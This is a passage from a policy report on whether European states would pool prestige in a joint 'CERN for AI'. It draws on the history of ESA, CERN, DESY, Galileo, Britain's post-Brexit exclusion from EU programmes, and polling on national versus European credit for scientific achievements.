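The table leaves out military programmes, which made up a quarter of French government space spending in 2025, according to the OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026). Including them lowers ESA's share of that spending to about a third.

Spy satellites and military communications have stayed mostly under national control. Germany is replacing its ageing SAR-Lupe radar satellites with a new national system, SARah, according to Breaking Defense's *German military to invest $41B in space capabilities* (2025). France launched its CSO-3 reconnaissance satellite in 2025 on the joint Ariane 6 rocket but kept command of the satellite. Britain's defence ministry plans to spend £420 million on new space capabilities by 2030, according to the UK government's *UK Space Strategy Annex*.

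Some science has also stayed national. MicroCarb, a French-led satellite that measures carbon dioxide, went up in 2025 on another joint rocket, Vega C.

Launchers are a more complicated case, because France did give up a national rocket. In 1965 its Diamant made France the third country to put a satellite into orbit with its own launcher. France ended Diamant in 1975 to concentrate on Ariane, which it also led, so most of the prestige and engineering experience stayed in France. Britain cancelled its Black Arrow programme to save money before the rocket launched a satellite in 1971, and did not lead a joint rocket afterwards.

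### Germany's military space plan

In September 2025, German defence minister Boris Pistorius announced in a speech to industry that Germany would finance military space projects worth €35 billion by 2030 (*Englische Rede*, 2025). That is about €7 billion a year, roughly four times the annual value of Germany's pledge to ESA two months later. Only about €292 million of the ESA pledge comes from the defence ministry, according to DLR's *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025).

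The money is meant to pay for satellites for early warning, reconnaissance and communications, better protection against jamming and cyberattacks, radars and telescopes to watch other states' satellites, and a military control centre. Pistorius also wanted small rockets that could launch at short notice. His reasons were mainly military. Two Russian satellites were tracking commercial satellites that the German armed forces used, and a Russian cyberattack on a satellite network in 2022 had disrupted control of almost 6,000 German wind turbines.

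He said the plan would complement EU and NATO programmes. The plan overlaps most with IRIS², the EU's planned satellite network for secure communications, which the European Commission wants to start launching in 2030. In August 2025 France and Germany agreed to push IRIS² forward quickly. Yet according to Altagrove's *German defense minister says space investment will total $41 billion*, German officials and industry were saying that year that Germany was ready to build its own broadband constellation and also be a customer of IRIS². It was not clear whether the new government shared this view.

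A German constellation alongside the European IRIS² would look like a hedge in case IRIS² is late or disappointing. It would also give the German armed forces a network under their own command and provide work for German companies. Nguyen (2026), in *Germany launches €35 billion military space program*, describes a new satellite network as central to the plan, which aims in part to reduce dependence on non-European providers. IRIS² would also serve that aim, so the aim cannot explain why Germany would need a separate network.

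France and Germany chose a compromise between national and joint systems for early warning of missile attacks. Under a programme called JEWEL, each country will launch one or two satellites around 2030, which will form a single network that other EU states can join. Each government will benefit from its partner's satellites and still have its own if the partnership ends.

Germany's plan has also affected its standing among its partners. Pistorius wanted his country to be "a driving force among European nations". In a report on the 2026 budget, the French Senate mentioned the €35 billion alongside Germany's larger contribution to ESA, and was relieved that France would at least remain ESA's second-largest contributor. It warned of a risk of *déclassement*, or loss of rank, but also worried that a smaller contribution would bring French satellite makers fewer contracts.

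The Space Review reported that at the Bremen meeting, Aschbacher asked governments to put more money into ESA and not only into their national programmes. ESA (2026) estimates that public spending on space in Europe rose by 12 per cent in 2025, to €13.5 billion, mainly because of national defence budgets, led by Germany's. Civil programmes still made up 84 per cent of the total, compared with 33 per cent in the United States.

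### The accelerators that closed

In particle physics, national programmes did shrink. CERN put little pressure on national budgets in its first decade, when European economies were growing fast, but its second large accelerator, which started up in 1976, was much more expensive. Hallonsten writes that this machine and its successors monopolised most national budgets for particle physics and left CERN and DESY in Hamburg as Europe's only centres for experiments in the field. He suggests that governments may have foreseen this, which would help explain why they fought so hard over the accelerator's site.

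Britain closed both of its large particle physics machines. NINA, an electron accelerator at Daresbury in north-west England, stopped in 1977, and Nimrod, a proton accelerator at the Rutherford Laboratory near Oxford, stopped in 1978. France converted its machines to other uses. It rebuilt Saturne, a proton accelerator near Paris, for nuclear physics in 1978, and the electron colliders at Orsay were last used as X-ray sources.

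Britain's education and science secretary, Shirley Williams, told Parliament that Daresbury's accelerator had closed and Rutherford's soon would "in view of alternative facilities available through international collaboration" (Hansard, 1978). The savings would go to other fields, particularly engineering. She also said that Britain was phasing out its Skylark research rockets and expected to build no more national satellites after the one in preparation.

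The government closed the accelerators because it wanted to spend more on other research and because British physicists could work at CERN, where the new accelerator had more than fifty times Nimrod's energy. The research council was not short of money. Williams said its allocation for 1978–79 would be larger in real terms than the previous year's.

CERN's funding system made closures of national laboratories more likely. Suppose a country spends £100 million a year on particle physics, including £40 million on CERN. If the CERN bill rises to £60 million and the total stays the same, domestic spending falls from £60 million to £40 million. The government cannot reduce its share of CERN's budget on its own, so it has to cut at home even if it thinks the national laboratory is as useful as before. ESA's optional programmes give governments more choice, and military satellites usually have a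 separate budget.

The same thing happened thirty years later, in 2008, when Britain's physics research council, STFC, had a shortfall of £80 million. One of its directors told Physics Today (*New UK research council abruptly abandons some major international projects*) that CERN's new collider had to be its first priority in particle physics. The council withdrew from other projects, including some international ones.

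It is harder to find evidence that pride in CERN made national machines seem unnecessary. Williams did not mention Britain's standing, although ministers might not discuss such a motive openly. The order of events is better evidence against this motive. Britain refused to join the new accelerator in 1968, joined once the design was cheaper, and closed its own machines soon after the new one began to work. If satisfied pride had led to the closures, they should have followed CERN's greatest successes, but CERN's first Nobel Prize came in 1984, six years after Nimrod closed.

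Membership may still have made the closures easier to accept, since Britain kept its place in one of the world's leading laboratories. Few voters had probably heard of the machines, so closing them would have drawn little public objection and lost the government little prestige. When the House of Commons debated the 1968 refusal, the member who opened the debate, at 3.16 in the morning, called the subject very important but admitted that he found it difficult to understand (Hansard (1968)).

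### Why DESY survived

West Germany was CERN's largest contributor and could also afford a major laboratory of its own, DESY. DESY avoided duplicating CERN's work by specialising in electrons, while CERN's largest machines of the 1970s accelerated protons. In 1979 experiments at DESY found the first direct evidence of the gluon, the particle that binds quarks together. From the mid-1960s DESY also supplied X-rays to chemists and biologists, who became a second group of supporters.

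Even DESY eventually stopped running its own particle collider. In 2001 its physicists proposed a much larger one, TESLA, estimated to cost at least €3.5 billion. The German research ministry was more interested in the X-ray laser included in the design, separately estimated at €648 million. That laser became the European XFEL, and DESY switched off its last particle collider in 2007. Germany had reasons besides cost, because governments in many countries were moving money from particle physics to research with more practical uses. But here too, the national programme ended when its next machine became too expensive for one country, and the laboratory continued with other work.

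### Asking a state to stop

None of these governments closed a national programme as a condition of joining. Britain shut down its NINA accelerator 23 years after joining CERN, when British physicists were already using a better machine there. An AI treaty that required members to stop national work at the outset would make them rely on a body that had not yet produced anything. Letting national programmes continue until the joint one had overtaken them would be closer to the British experience, though members might use the interval to build up rivals.

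States that gave up a major national programme or company usually received control of the joint project in return. France led Ariane after it ended its Diamant rocket programme, and France and Germany merged their aircraft makers into a company in which they had equal power. Only one or two members of any project can have this much control, and a junior partner could not expect it.

Military use is a greater obstacle to pooling. The accelerators that closed had no military role, but many of the satellites that governments kept did. Frontier AI has civil and military uses, so even a government that gained prestige from a joint research model might still insist on its own model for defence.

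Members would also find it difficult to check whether a state had really stopped its national AI effort. An accelerator is hard to hide, and the Rutherford Laboratory reused Nimrod's site for a neutron source. National AI efforts, however, rely on data centres and skilled staff, which a member would also need in order to use the joint project's models. A state could therefore keep much of what it needed for a hedge and truthfully describe it as preparation for membership.

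## What exclusion showed about membership after Brexit

A state that gave up its own AI programme for a place in a joint one would need to be sure of keeping that place. An insecure place also brings less status, because other states will think less of a membership that may soon end. Britain's departure from the EU on 31 January 2020 tested both points, because Britain kept its place in some European bodies and lost it in others.

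### Why Britain stayed in CERN and ESA

Brexit did not affect Britain's membership of CERN or ESA, because neither body is part of the EU. Under each body's treaty, the other members can expel a state by a two-thirds vote, but only if it has failed to meet its obligations.

The EU funds its programmes from its budget and decides which outsiders may join them. A country outside the EU can pay to take part, an arrangement called association, but it has to negotiate the terms.

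| | CERN and ESA | EU research and space programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain after Brexit | Full member | Outsider, unless associated |
| Vote | One on the Council | None |
| How long a place lasts | Until the state leaves | Until the programme ends, usually after seven years |
| How the others can end it | Two-thirds vote, after a breach of obligations | Declining to agree new terms |

### Galileo

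Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its open signal, but only governments and their armed forces may use the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted signal that is harder to jam. Britain had paid about €1.4 billion of an estimated €10 billion, according to The Conversation. British firms had supplied satellite payloads, part of the ground control system and software for the PRS. Britain also hosted sensor stations in the Falkland Islands and on Ascension Island.

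The dispute over Galileo began before Britain had left the EU. In January 2018 the European Commission wrote that British involvement in discussions about Galileo's future security "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. It shut British officials out of those discussions and British firms out of new security contracts. Verdict reported that the contracts could be worth €400 million to British companies.

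*UK participation in Galileo*, a technical note published by the UK government in May 2018, asked for unrestricted use of the PRS, access to all security information, a place at security meetings and the right to bid for every contract. In return, Britain offered to keep paying and to give up its seats at other Galileo meetings. According to Reaction, the EU would let Britain use the PRS but not help to develop it. Britain refused those terms because it could not have checked the signal's integrity, and so could not have relied on it for defence.

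Britain also warned that excluding its industry could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to the cost. In December 2017 the two sides had left space assets out of the Brexit financial settlement. Britain argued in the note that it had accepted this because it expected to keep full access, so the two sides should discuss its past payments if it lost that access. PoliticsHome's *Britain hits out at Brussels with 'strong objections' over Galileo satellite exclusion* described the government as ready to recoup its costs, but Britain did not get the money back.

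ESA manages Galileo procurement for the EU, but Britain's ESA membership did not secure its companies the right to bid for the next phase of contracts. On 13 June 2018, ESA's Council agreed to go ahead with that phase. Ministers protested the next day in a House of Commons debate, *Galileo Programme* (2018).

The Centre for European Reform (2018) found it hard to separate security from economic interests in this dispute, and status is even harder to isolate. Britain's complaint that the Commission's wording implied a lack of trust was about status. But Britain was willing to give up general seats while it insisted on contracts and security information, so status was probably a secondary concern.

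In 2018 the government committed £92 million to an 18-month study of a national satellite navigation system. *UK government reboots independent GPS plans* (Tyson, 2020) repeats a Daily Telegraph figure of £5 billion for the system itself, about four times what Britain had paid towards Galileo. The government closed the project in September 2020, by which time it had spent £64 million, according to the blog post *Beam me up, Scotty!* (2020). GPS World's *With new space program, UK continues march to more holistic PNT* (2020) cites sources who said the system would have cost far more than the government wanted to spend and added little to what existing satellites provided.

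The UK government's announcement, *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK*, promised a study of newer and more varied options. It quoted the head of the UK Space Agency as saying that Britain was "entirely dependent on foreign systems", and it gave Galileo as an example. Less than eight months after Brexit, the government was describing as foreign a system that Britain had helped to design and pay for. The government had a reason to stress dependence, since it was promoting a national alternative, but it would hardly have put Galileo in the same category as America's GPS if it had still expected to share in Galileo's prestige.

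### Horizon Europe and Copernicus

Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, with a budget of €95.5 billion, and Copernicus is its Earth observation programme. In December 2020 Britain and the EU agreed in principle that Britain would associate to both. The EU then delayed association during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, which was unrelated to research. They settled that dispute in February 2023 and, after months of bargaining over money, reached a deal on the programmes in September. Association began on 1 January 2024.

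During the delay, British researchers could still apply to Horizon Europe with European partners. If they succeeded, the national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation, paid them in place of the EU under a government guarantee. Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026) notes that British institutions could not lead research consortia or hold grants from the European Research Council (ERC), whose prestigious grants fund individual scientists. The government could replace the money but not the leading role or the ERC title, and British universities wanted those back too. Their representatives stress that Horizon had a value beyond financial certainty. These representatives have an interest in a large research budget, but the guarantee had already given the universities money.

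British results suffered while Britain was excluded. In the part of Horizon Europe that includes the ERC and research fellowships, Britain's share of funding was 8 per cent in 2023 and 14 per cent in 2024, its first year of association. Britain's share of awards across the EU's research programmes had been falling since 2014, two years before the Brexit referendum, so exclusion does not explain all of the earlier decline. But the end of exclusion is the most likely explanation for so sharp a recovery in a single year.

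Individual scientists recovered fastest. According to the UK government, projects led from Britain won 65 of the 349 ERC grants in one round for mid-career researchers, more than those led from any other country. Science|Business' *Following a post-Brexit hiatus, UK researchers now lead MSCA and ERC funding* ranks Britain first in 2025 for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and second for ERC grants. *Research and innovation* (Evroux, 2026) reports that Britain was taking part in almost 6,000 projects by January 2026.

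Collaborative research took longer to recover. In July 2025 the Russell Group, which represents large research universities, put British participation at 60 to 70 per cent of its former level (Science|Business' *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group*). The deal came so late that researchers had little time to find partners before the first deadlines. While a good scientist can win a personal grant within months of becoming eligible, a consortium depends on partners in several countries, who had spent three years unsure whether a British member would be a liability.

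The terms of Britain's return reflected its weaker position. Britain did not have to pay for the years it missed, and it gets an automatic rebate if its researchers win significantly less than it contributes. Horizon Europe has no equivalent of ESA's geographical return, so the rebate gives Britain a limited version of the protection every ESA member has. Minutes of a joint meeting, the European Commission's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2025), record that British officials expected the financial adjustments to be significant.

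In Copernicus, British firms can bid for contracts and the government has full access to the emergency mapping service. But Britain is only an observer in the programme's governance, and it told the committee that it wanted British industry to be more involved. It also asked the EU to avoid a long gap before the next research programme, which is due to run from 2028 to 2034. The Commission replied that formal talks could begin only after EU legislators had agreed the law creating that programme. Britain could therefore temporarily lose its place again even without a new dispute.

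### Switzerland's exclusion and return

Switzerland hosts CERN and belongs to ESA, but it too lost its place in EU research. Talks on an agreement to govern its wider relations with the EU broke down in 2021, and the EU treated Switzerland as an outsider in its research programmes until the end of 2024. According to *Horizon package 2021–2027*, published by the state secretariat for research (SERI), the Swiss government provided CHF 2.6 billion to replace the missing funds. It paid Swiss partners in European projects directly and set up national substitutes for ERC grants.

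Switzerland also lost its part in building the ITER fusion reactor, because it had joined through the EU's agency for the project. Russia kept its place in ITER, so the legal form of participation mattered more than how well a country got on with its partners.

Switzerland's return took about a year. Negotiators finished in December 2024, and Swiss researchers could lead projects again from January 2025. Parliament approved CHF 666 million for that year's compulsory contribution (economiesuisse, *Parliament secures participation in EU research programs*, 2025). Ministers signed the agreement in Bern on 10 November. The Commission finished vetting Switzerland on 12 December for the 2026–27 Horizon calls in sensitive fields such as AI and quantum technology, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025). Some calls remained open only to the EU and its closest neighbours. The agreement is part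 of a larger package on Swiss relations with the EU, so Swiss access to research still depends partly on other issues.

In February 2025 von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success in AI. For *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, Swissinfo asked the Commission whether Switzerland could take part. A spokeswoman replied that the initiative was "normally" for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, said Swiss access would depend solely on political choices.

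### Access to European AI computing

The EU has since given both countries a good deal of access to AI computing. Most of it comes through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and other participating states that buys supercomputers and funds related research. Under EuroHPC's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, researchers in any country associated to Horizon Europe can apply for the EU's share of time on EuroHPC's newer machines.

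| | Britain | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Time on EuroHPC's newer supercomputers | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive Horizon Europe calls, including AI, 2025–27 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| AI grants from the Digital Europe programme | No | Yes, 2025–27 |
| Link to the EU's AI Factories | Edinburgh | HEARTS, mainly for weather and environmental modelling |

Britain joined EuroHPC in May 2024, but only the part that Horizon Europe funds. It does not pay into Digital Europe, a separate programme, so it cannot receive grants from there. The UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* says that the EU will reimburse Britain where restrictions apply to Horizon money.

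AI Factories are supercomputing centres that also help companies and researchers develop AI. In October 2025 there were 19, all in EU member states. The European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025) lists Britain and Switzerland among the countries that would get an "antenna", a national centre offering remote access to the factories' machines. Switzerland's antenna works with factories in Finland, Spain, Sweden and Italy, according to GGBA's *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new "HEARTS" antenna* (2025). Britain's works with one in Stuttgart. The British antenna was still a pilot in autumn 2026, according to EPCC's *UK AI Factory Antenna represented at EuroHPC User Days 2026* (2026).

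The EU has recently opened its computing projects to more outside countries and companies. Canada became EuroHPC's 39th participating state on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026)). That week the EU was also inviting companies from Britain, the United States, Japan and India to help build as many as seven AI "gigafactories", which are much larger computing centres. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) describes the invitation as a way to attract capital.

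This access is useful but brings little prestige. A British team that trains a model in Stuttgart is a customer of a German centre, and its access depends on an association that ends with Horizon Europe in 2027. Britain can accept such terms more easily than it could with Galileo because it has its own AI supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge.

### How far a treaty protects a member

A treaty body protects its members better than an EU programme does, because the other members cannot expel one over an unrelated dispute. This protection does not extend to partners without full membership, such as Russia at CERN. It also does not cover everything the body does, as British companies found when ESA bought satellites for the EU. If an AI laboratory had its own treaty but relied on EU programmes for its computers, a member outside the EU could keep its vote but lose access to them.

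Governments may not want to make the guarantee too strong. Partners in a frontier AI project would share technology of military value, and they might need to remove a member that leaked it or became hostile. The Commission justified Britain's exclusion from Galileo's secure work on similar grounds, although Britain was still a member state and a military ally of most of the others. A treaty could limit expulsion to listed breaches and let an independent court decide whether one had occurred. It could also entitle an expelled state to keep copies of the models it had helped pay for, though the other members would be reluctant to promise that to a state they no longer trusted.

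Without such terms, a state that had closed its own programme would be worse off than Britain was in 2018. Britain still had capable satellite firms and could fall back on GPS, yet it spent two years planning a replacement for Galileo and never built one.

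## Whether publics credit their own nation or Europe

Voters may not care what a joint body achieves, even if a treaty secures their government's place in it. Pooled prestige helps a government at home only if its citizens have heard of the achievement, give their own country some of the credit, and feel prouder or more willing to pay as a result. Surveys cover awareness fairly well, but the evidence on credit and pride is mostly indirect.

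Much of the polling comes from surveys that ESA and the European Commission commissioned about their own programmes. ESA argued that its 2018 poll strongly endorsed the proposals it would put to ministers in 2019, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europeans back EU space program*. Some of the answers are awkward for ESA, but several questions list benefits and no drawbacks.

### What people know

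For the 2018 poll, Harris Interactive questioned 5,227 adults in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. On average, 83 per cent had heard of ESA, but only 37 per cent knew precisely what it was (ESA (2019)). Respondents guessed that space activities cost each citizen €245 a year, while ESA put the true figure at about €10. Harris asked a similar question about space exploration six years later, and the average guess was €724. Nearly two-thirds of people in the later poll guessed at least €100, so the overestimate was not just the result of a few very high guesses.

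People seem to know the EU's space programmes less well than they know ESA. A Eurobarometer, one of the Commission's regular opinion surveys, found that 57 per cent had heard of Galileo, up from 40 per cent in 2007 (Research Professional News' *Space awareness increases* (2012)). In January 2026 the Commission surveyed 27,292 people in all 27 member states for *The European Union in defence and space* (2026). When asked about Galileo, Copernicus and IRIS², 45 per cent said such programmes had an important impact on the European economy, but only 32 per cent said the same about everyday life.

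### Whom they credit

ESA's most detailed recent poll, which Lévy, Gautier and Stralla (2025) report in *International survey about space exploration*, covered 8,922 people in eight countries between 27 December 2024 and 6 January 2025. It asked whether various players had an important role in space exploration today. These are the shares who said yes in the five European countries:

| Respondents in | Europe | Their own country |
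|---|---|---|
| France | 77% | 73% |
| Germany | 77% | 63% |
| Spain | 82% | 56% |
| Italy | 78% | 67% |
| Britain | 79% | 76% |

In every country, more people said yes for Europe than for their own nation, as they had in 2018. In France the two figures add up to 150 per cent, so at least half of the respondents must have said yes for both. The same calculation gives a minimum of 38 per cent in Spain, the lowest of any country. Pooled prestige requires that people don't see Europe's importance as coming at their own country's expense, and most evidently don't.

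The ratings do not match how much each country pays. Germany contributes the most to ESA, but only the Spanish rated their own country lower than the Germans rated theirs. Britain paid far less than Germany, France or Italy and got the highest rating from its own citizens. The poll offers little evidence that governments can win more recognition from their voters by contributing more.

Status also depends on what outsiders think. In the Harris poll, 74 per cent of Americans, 75 per cent of Japanese and 88 per cent of Indians said Europe had an important role. The Indian figure is weaker evidence of Europe's standing, because 76 per cent of Indians said the same of Brazil, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. Harris did not ask people outside Europe about individual European countries, so the poll cannot show whether Europe's reputation abroad improves that of its members.

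Political scientists have studied credit, as distinct from having an important role, more directly, though for public policy rather than scientific achievements. Hobolt (2012) uses a 2009 survey of 27,000 people across the EU in *Blaming Europe?*. For health care, 70 per cent held their national government responsible, 20 per cent named both levels and 8 per cent named the EU. For interest rates, which the European Central Bank set for the euro countries, 37 per cent still named the national government, 33 per cent both and 26 per cent the EU. Many people therefore recognise shared responsibility, but they think of their own government first.

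Their answers also depend on what they think of the EU. Hobolt, Tilley and Wittrock's *Listening to the Government* (2011) describes an experiment with 222 people in Oxford. Each participant read one news article about the British economy and one about health care. The articles contained either good or bad news, which they attributed to either a British minister or a European commissioner. Participants then rated how responsible the British government and the EU were for each subject, on a scale from 0 to 10. When the economic news came from the British minister, the study's estimates imply these ratings for the EU:

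| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Strong supporter of the EU | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Strong opponent of the EU | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Supporters of the EU held it more responsible for success than for failure, and opponents did the reverse. This pattern disappeared when the news came from a commissioner, whom participants seem to have ignored. Hobolt and Tilley's *Who's in charge?* found a similar bias in a survey of all 27 member states, where attitudes to the EU affected people's answers more than the actual division of powers did.

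If joint science works the same way, a national minister could persuade voters of a joint success more easily than the head of the joint body could. This inference rests on a small, unusually well-educated British sample. People also have weaker feelings about ESA or CERN than about the EU, so the bias may be smaller. It would be larger for a body that voters saw as an arm of the EU.

Hobolt found that, in speeches on the economy from 2008 to 2012, the heads of government of Britain, Germany and Ireland credited their own governments with successes. They rarely blamed the EU for the crisis and instead spoke of a responsibility shared by all Europeans.

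### Reflected glory

People can take pride in a success they did nothing to bring about. In *Basking in Reflected Glory*, Cialdini, Borden and colleagues (1976) found that during the 1973 football season, more students at seven American universities wore clothing with their university's name or emblem to class on the Monday after their team had won. In a second study, callers gave 173 students a short quiz and then asked how one of their team's games had ended. Students used the word "we", as in "we won", in 32 per cent of descriptions of a win and 18 per cent of descriptions of a defeat.

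Nearly all of that difference came from students who had just heard from the caller that they had done badly in the quiz. Among them, 40 per cent said "we" about a win and 14 per cent about a defeat. Students who believed they had done well said "we" almost equally often for both. If the same holds for nations, a joint success should appeal most to people who feel that their country has fallen behind.

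In a third study, with 170 students, Cialdini and colleagues tested their argument that a connection to a winner is worth less when the listener has the same connection. If they are right, a German would gain more by boasting about a European spacecraft to an American than to a French colleague. Some callers told the students they worked for the students' own university, and others claimed to be from out of town. Each student described one important win and one disappointing result.

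Overall, the students again said "we" about twice as often for the win (26 per cent) as for the disappointing result (13.5 per cent). But the evidence on sharing is weak. When callers asked about the disappointing result first, 21 per cent of students speaking to an outsider said "we" only for the win, against 14 per cent of those speaking to someone from the university. When callers asked about the win first, the figures were 3 per cent with outsiders and 11 per cent with insiders, the opposite of what the argument implies. Across both orders, 11 of 86 students did so with outsiders and 11 of 84 with insiders, almost the same rate.

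Jensen, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Forty years of BIRGing*, repeated the first two studies. Students were more than twice as likely to wear their university's clothing after a win, but the researchers did not reproduce the result of the telephone study. The basic effect therefore looks sound for clothing and less certain for speech. None of this work tested people who belonged to both a nation and Europe, so it supports only the general idea that membership is enough for pride.

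### Headlines about a comet and a particle

On 12 November 2014, ESA's Rosetta mission landed the small probe Philae on a comet. BBC News' *Comet probe landing* collected reactions from the European press. A Munich tabloid announced "Comet, we're here!" and Spain's El Correo wrote "We're on a comet". Both used the pronoun that Cialdini and colleagues had counted, though "we" here could mean the nation, Europe or humanity. A Bavarian newspaper hailed "Europe's success". Italy's Corriere della Sera credited Europe's probe and, in the same article, called Italian science's contribution essential. A paper in Ukraine, which does not belong to ESA, wrote of a "Ukrainian comet" because Ukrainian scientists had discovered it.

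These examples show that journalists can present an achievement as both national and European. They do not show how common this was, because the BBC chose striking headlines and did not count them.

ESA had also encouraged the national angles. *The Strategy and Implementation of the Rosetta Communication Campaign*, by three ESA staff (Bauer, Landeau-Constantin and McCaughrean, 2016), explains that member states expect visibility, especially at home. ESA held weekly teleconferences with national space agencies and research institutes, tried to balance attention among them, and sent out drafts early so that each could add its own angle. The French space agency built an event in Paris around ESA's live broadcast, and President Hollande attended. This shows that governments wanted a national share of the publicity, but not whether their voters did.

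The discovery of the Higgs boson brought similar claims from the United States, which was not a member of CERN. More than 40 American institutions issued their own press releases about it, according to Fermilab Today. The New York Times celebrated the discovery but also published an essay about American physicists who feared being left behind (Corneliussen, *New York Times celebrates the Higgs boson story*). A study described by Mètode examined the metaphors journalists used and the air of mystery they gave the particle. *Promoting the Higgs boson as ‘discovery science’ news*, by Dorey, Holliman and colleagues, examined the work of CERN's communication staff. Neither study compares how often newspapers credited their own country and how often they credited Europe.

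### Pride and willingness to pay

The 2024–25 ESA poll comes closest to a question about pride. Of the Europeans polled, 76 per cent agreed that sending astronauts from their own country into space makes its young people more confident in their abilities. 85 per cent thought it gives a good image of cooperation between countries, so most people see no conflict between a national astronaut and a joint programme. Sweden and Poland bought flights for their own astronauts, but Harris did not ask about astronauts from other European countries, so the poll cannot show how much of the benefit depends on nationality.

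General surveys are even less specific. In a Eurobarometer published in February 2025, 83 per cent of people thought the overall influence of science and technology was positive (European Commission's *Do Europeans trust science?*), but the question wasn't about any one country's science. The International Social Survey Programme asks people how proud they are of their country's scientific and technological achievements, but a German who answers "very proud" might be thinking of CERN, or of cars and vaccines.

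In 2022 Harris polled more than 21,000 people in the 22 countries that then belonged to ESA, and over 80 per cent said Europe should pool its space activities to compete with other powers (ESA's *Strong European support for space to combat climate crisis*). Even in Britain, which was then leaving the EU, 85 per cent called pooling important in 2018 (ESA's *How much do European citizens know about space?*, 2019).

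Support for spending is weaker. In the 2024–25 poll, 88 per cent of Europeans polled had a positive view of space exploration, but 49 per cent thought it cost their country more than it brought in. The share who said European space activities received too little public funding fell from 50 per cent in 2019 to 37 per cent, although Harris changed the question's wording slightly. People who believe they pay €724 a year may be reluctant to pay more, and might answer differently if they knew the real cost. Governments pledged a record sum to ESA ten months after the poll, so they were probably not responding to public demand for more spending.

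### An experiment that would settle it

These polls cannot show whether a joint achievement brings a country less pride than a national one, because they never describe the same achievement in different ways. A survey experiment could do that. Researchers would choose a real mission for which the respondent's country had built an important instrument, so that every version of the story was true. They would then assign people at random to four groups:

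| Group | What the article describes |
|---|---|
| National | A discovery by an instrument from the respondent's country, with no mention of partners |
| Joint | A European discovery, made with an instrument from the respondent's country |
| European | A European discovery, with no mention of any country |
| Control | An unrelated subject |

The researchers would measure credit in two ways. People would rate their country and Europe separately, so both could score highly, as in full counting of scientific papers. People would also divide 100 points between the two, so giving more credit to one would leave less for the other, as in fractional counting. They would then rate their pride in each and split a fixed budget between a national space programme, a joint one and other public services.

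Pooled prestige would pass the test if the joint article raised national pride clearly above the control group's level, and about as much as the national article did. If only the national article raised it, governments would have good reason to keep their own programmes. If the European article raised it as much as the joint one, governments' work on national labels would look wasted, at least with domestic audiences.

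Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 per country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. They would probably need more to show that two articles had the same effect, and would have to decide in advance how small a difference to ignore. The countries should include a large contributor such as Germany, a junior partner such as Portugal, and Britain, which belongs to ESA but not to the EU. A sample of Americans could rate the standing of each European country after reading the same articles.

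Two variations would be easy to add. Half the articles could quote a national minister and half the head of the joint body, to test whether the Oxford result holds for science. Researchers could also replace the spacecraft with an AI model built jointly by several states, though they would have to present it as hypothetical. Because any pride an article inspires may fade quickly, researchers should question the same people again a month later.

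## "CERN for AI" and "Airbus for AI" in European policy

European politicians have cited CERN and Airbus to argue for spending on AI since the late 2010s. CERN's name suggests an open public laboratory, and Airbus's a commercial manufacturer. By December 2026, European governments had announced several joint AI projects, only one of which was a shared laboratory.

### What researchers asked for

Researchers invoked CERN before von der Leyen did. In 2018 a group of European AI scientists founded CLAIRE, a confederation of laboratories, and called for a network of research centres with a central facility modelled on CERN. They worried that talented people were leaving for American companies, much as CERN's founders had worried about physicists leaving for American accelerators. The European Commission's first communication on AI, published the same year, opened by comparing the technology to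 the steam engine and electricity. According to Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), the Commission feared falling behind from the start, since the United States had already invested nearly a billion euros in AI research.

Other groups used the phrase "CERN for AI" for different plans. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, petitioned for a publicly funded supercomputer with 100,000 AI chips. In March 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*, which also mentions an "AI moonshot" that CLAIRE had long advocated.

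In July 2024 CEPS, a Brussels think tank, reviewed these proposals in *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*. CEPS doubted that market forces alone would produce a fully European language model. The French company Mistral had just raised €600 million, but largely from North American companies, with French banks also investing.

"CERN for AI" could describe so many plans because AI researchers do not need to be in the same place as their computers. Physicists have to go to the accelerator to build a detector, but AI researchers can work remotely on a supercomputer in another country. Governments could therefore use the phrase for a plan to fund computers without founding a laboratory, or for one to link existing laboratories without building anything.

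### Von der Leyen's two versions

In July 2024, in her programme for a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen pledged a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. This became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. A year later the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), a partnership of research centres from 17 countries, won the competition to run a virtual institute under RAISE.

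A virtual institute avoids a contest over location and lets every partner announce the result at home. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026), a report by Poland's public science news service, reported that IDEAS, the only Polish partner, was helping to create an AI "superlaboratory" with the best centres in Europe. Pooled prestige requires this kind of claim, although ELAI had not yet discovered anything.

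In February 2025, von der Leyen applied the comparison to a different project when she announced a fund for AI gigafactories, the EU's planned computing centres. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) quotes her describing the plan as a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" that would serve all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest". Each centre would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, the number LAION had asked for. But LAION wanted a public research facility, whereas the gigafactories would need private investors who expected a return.

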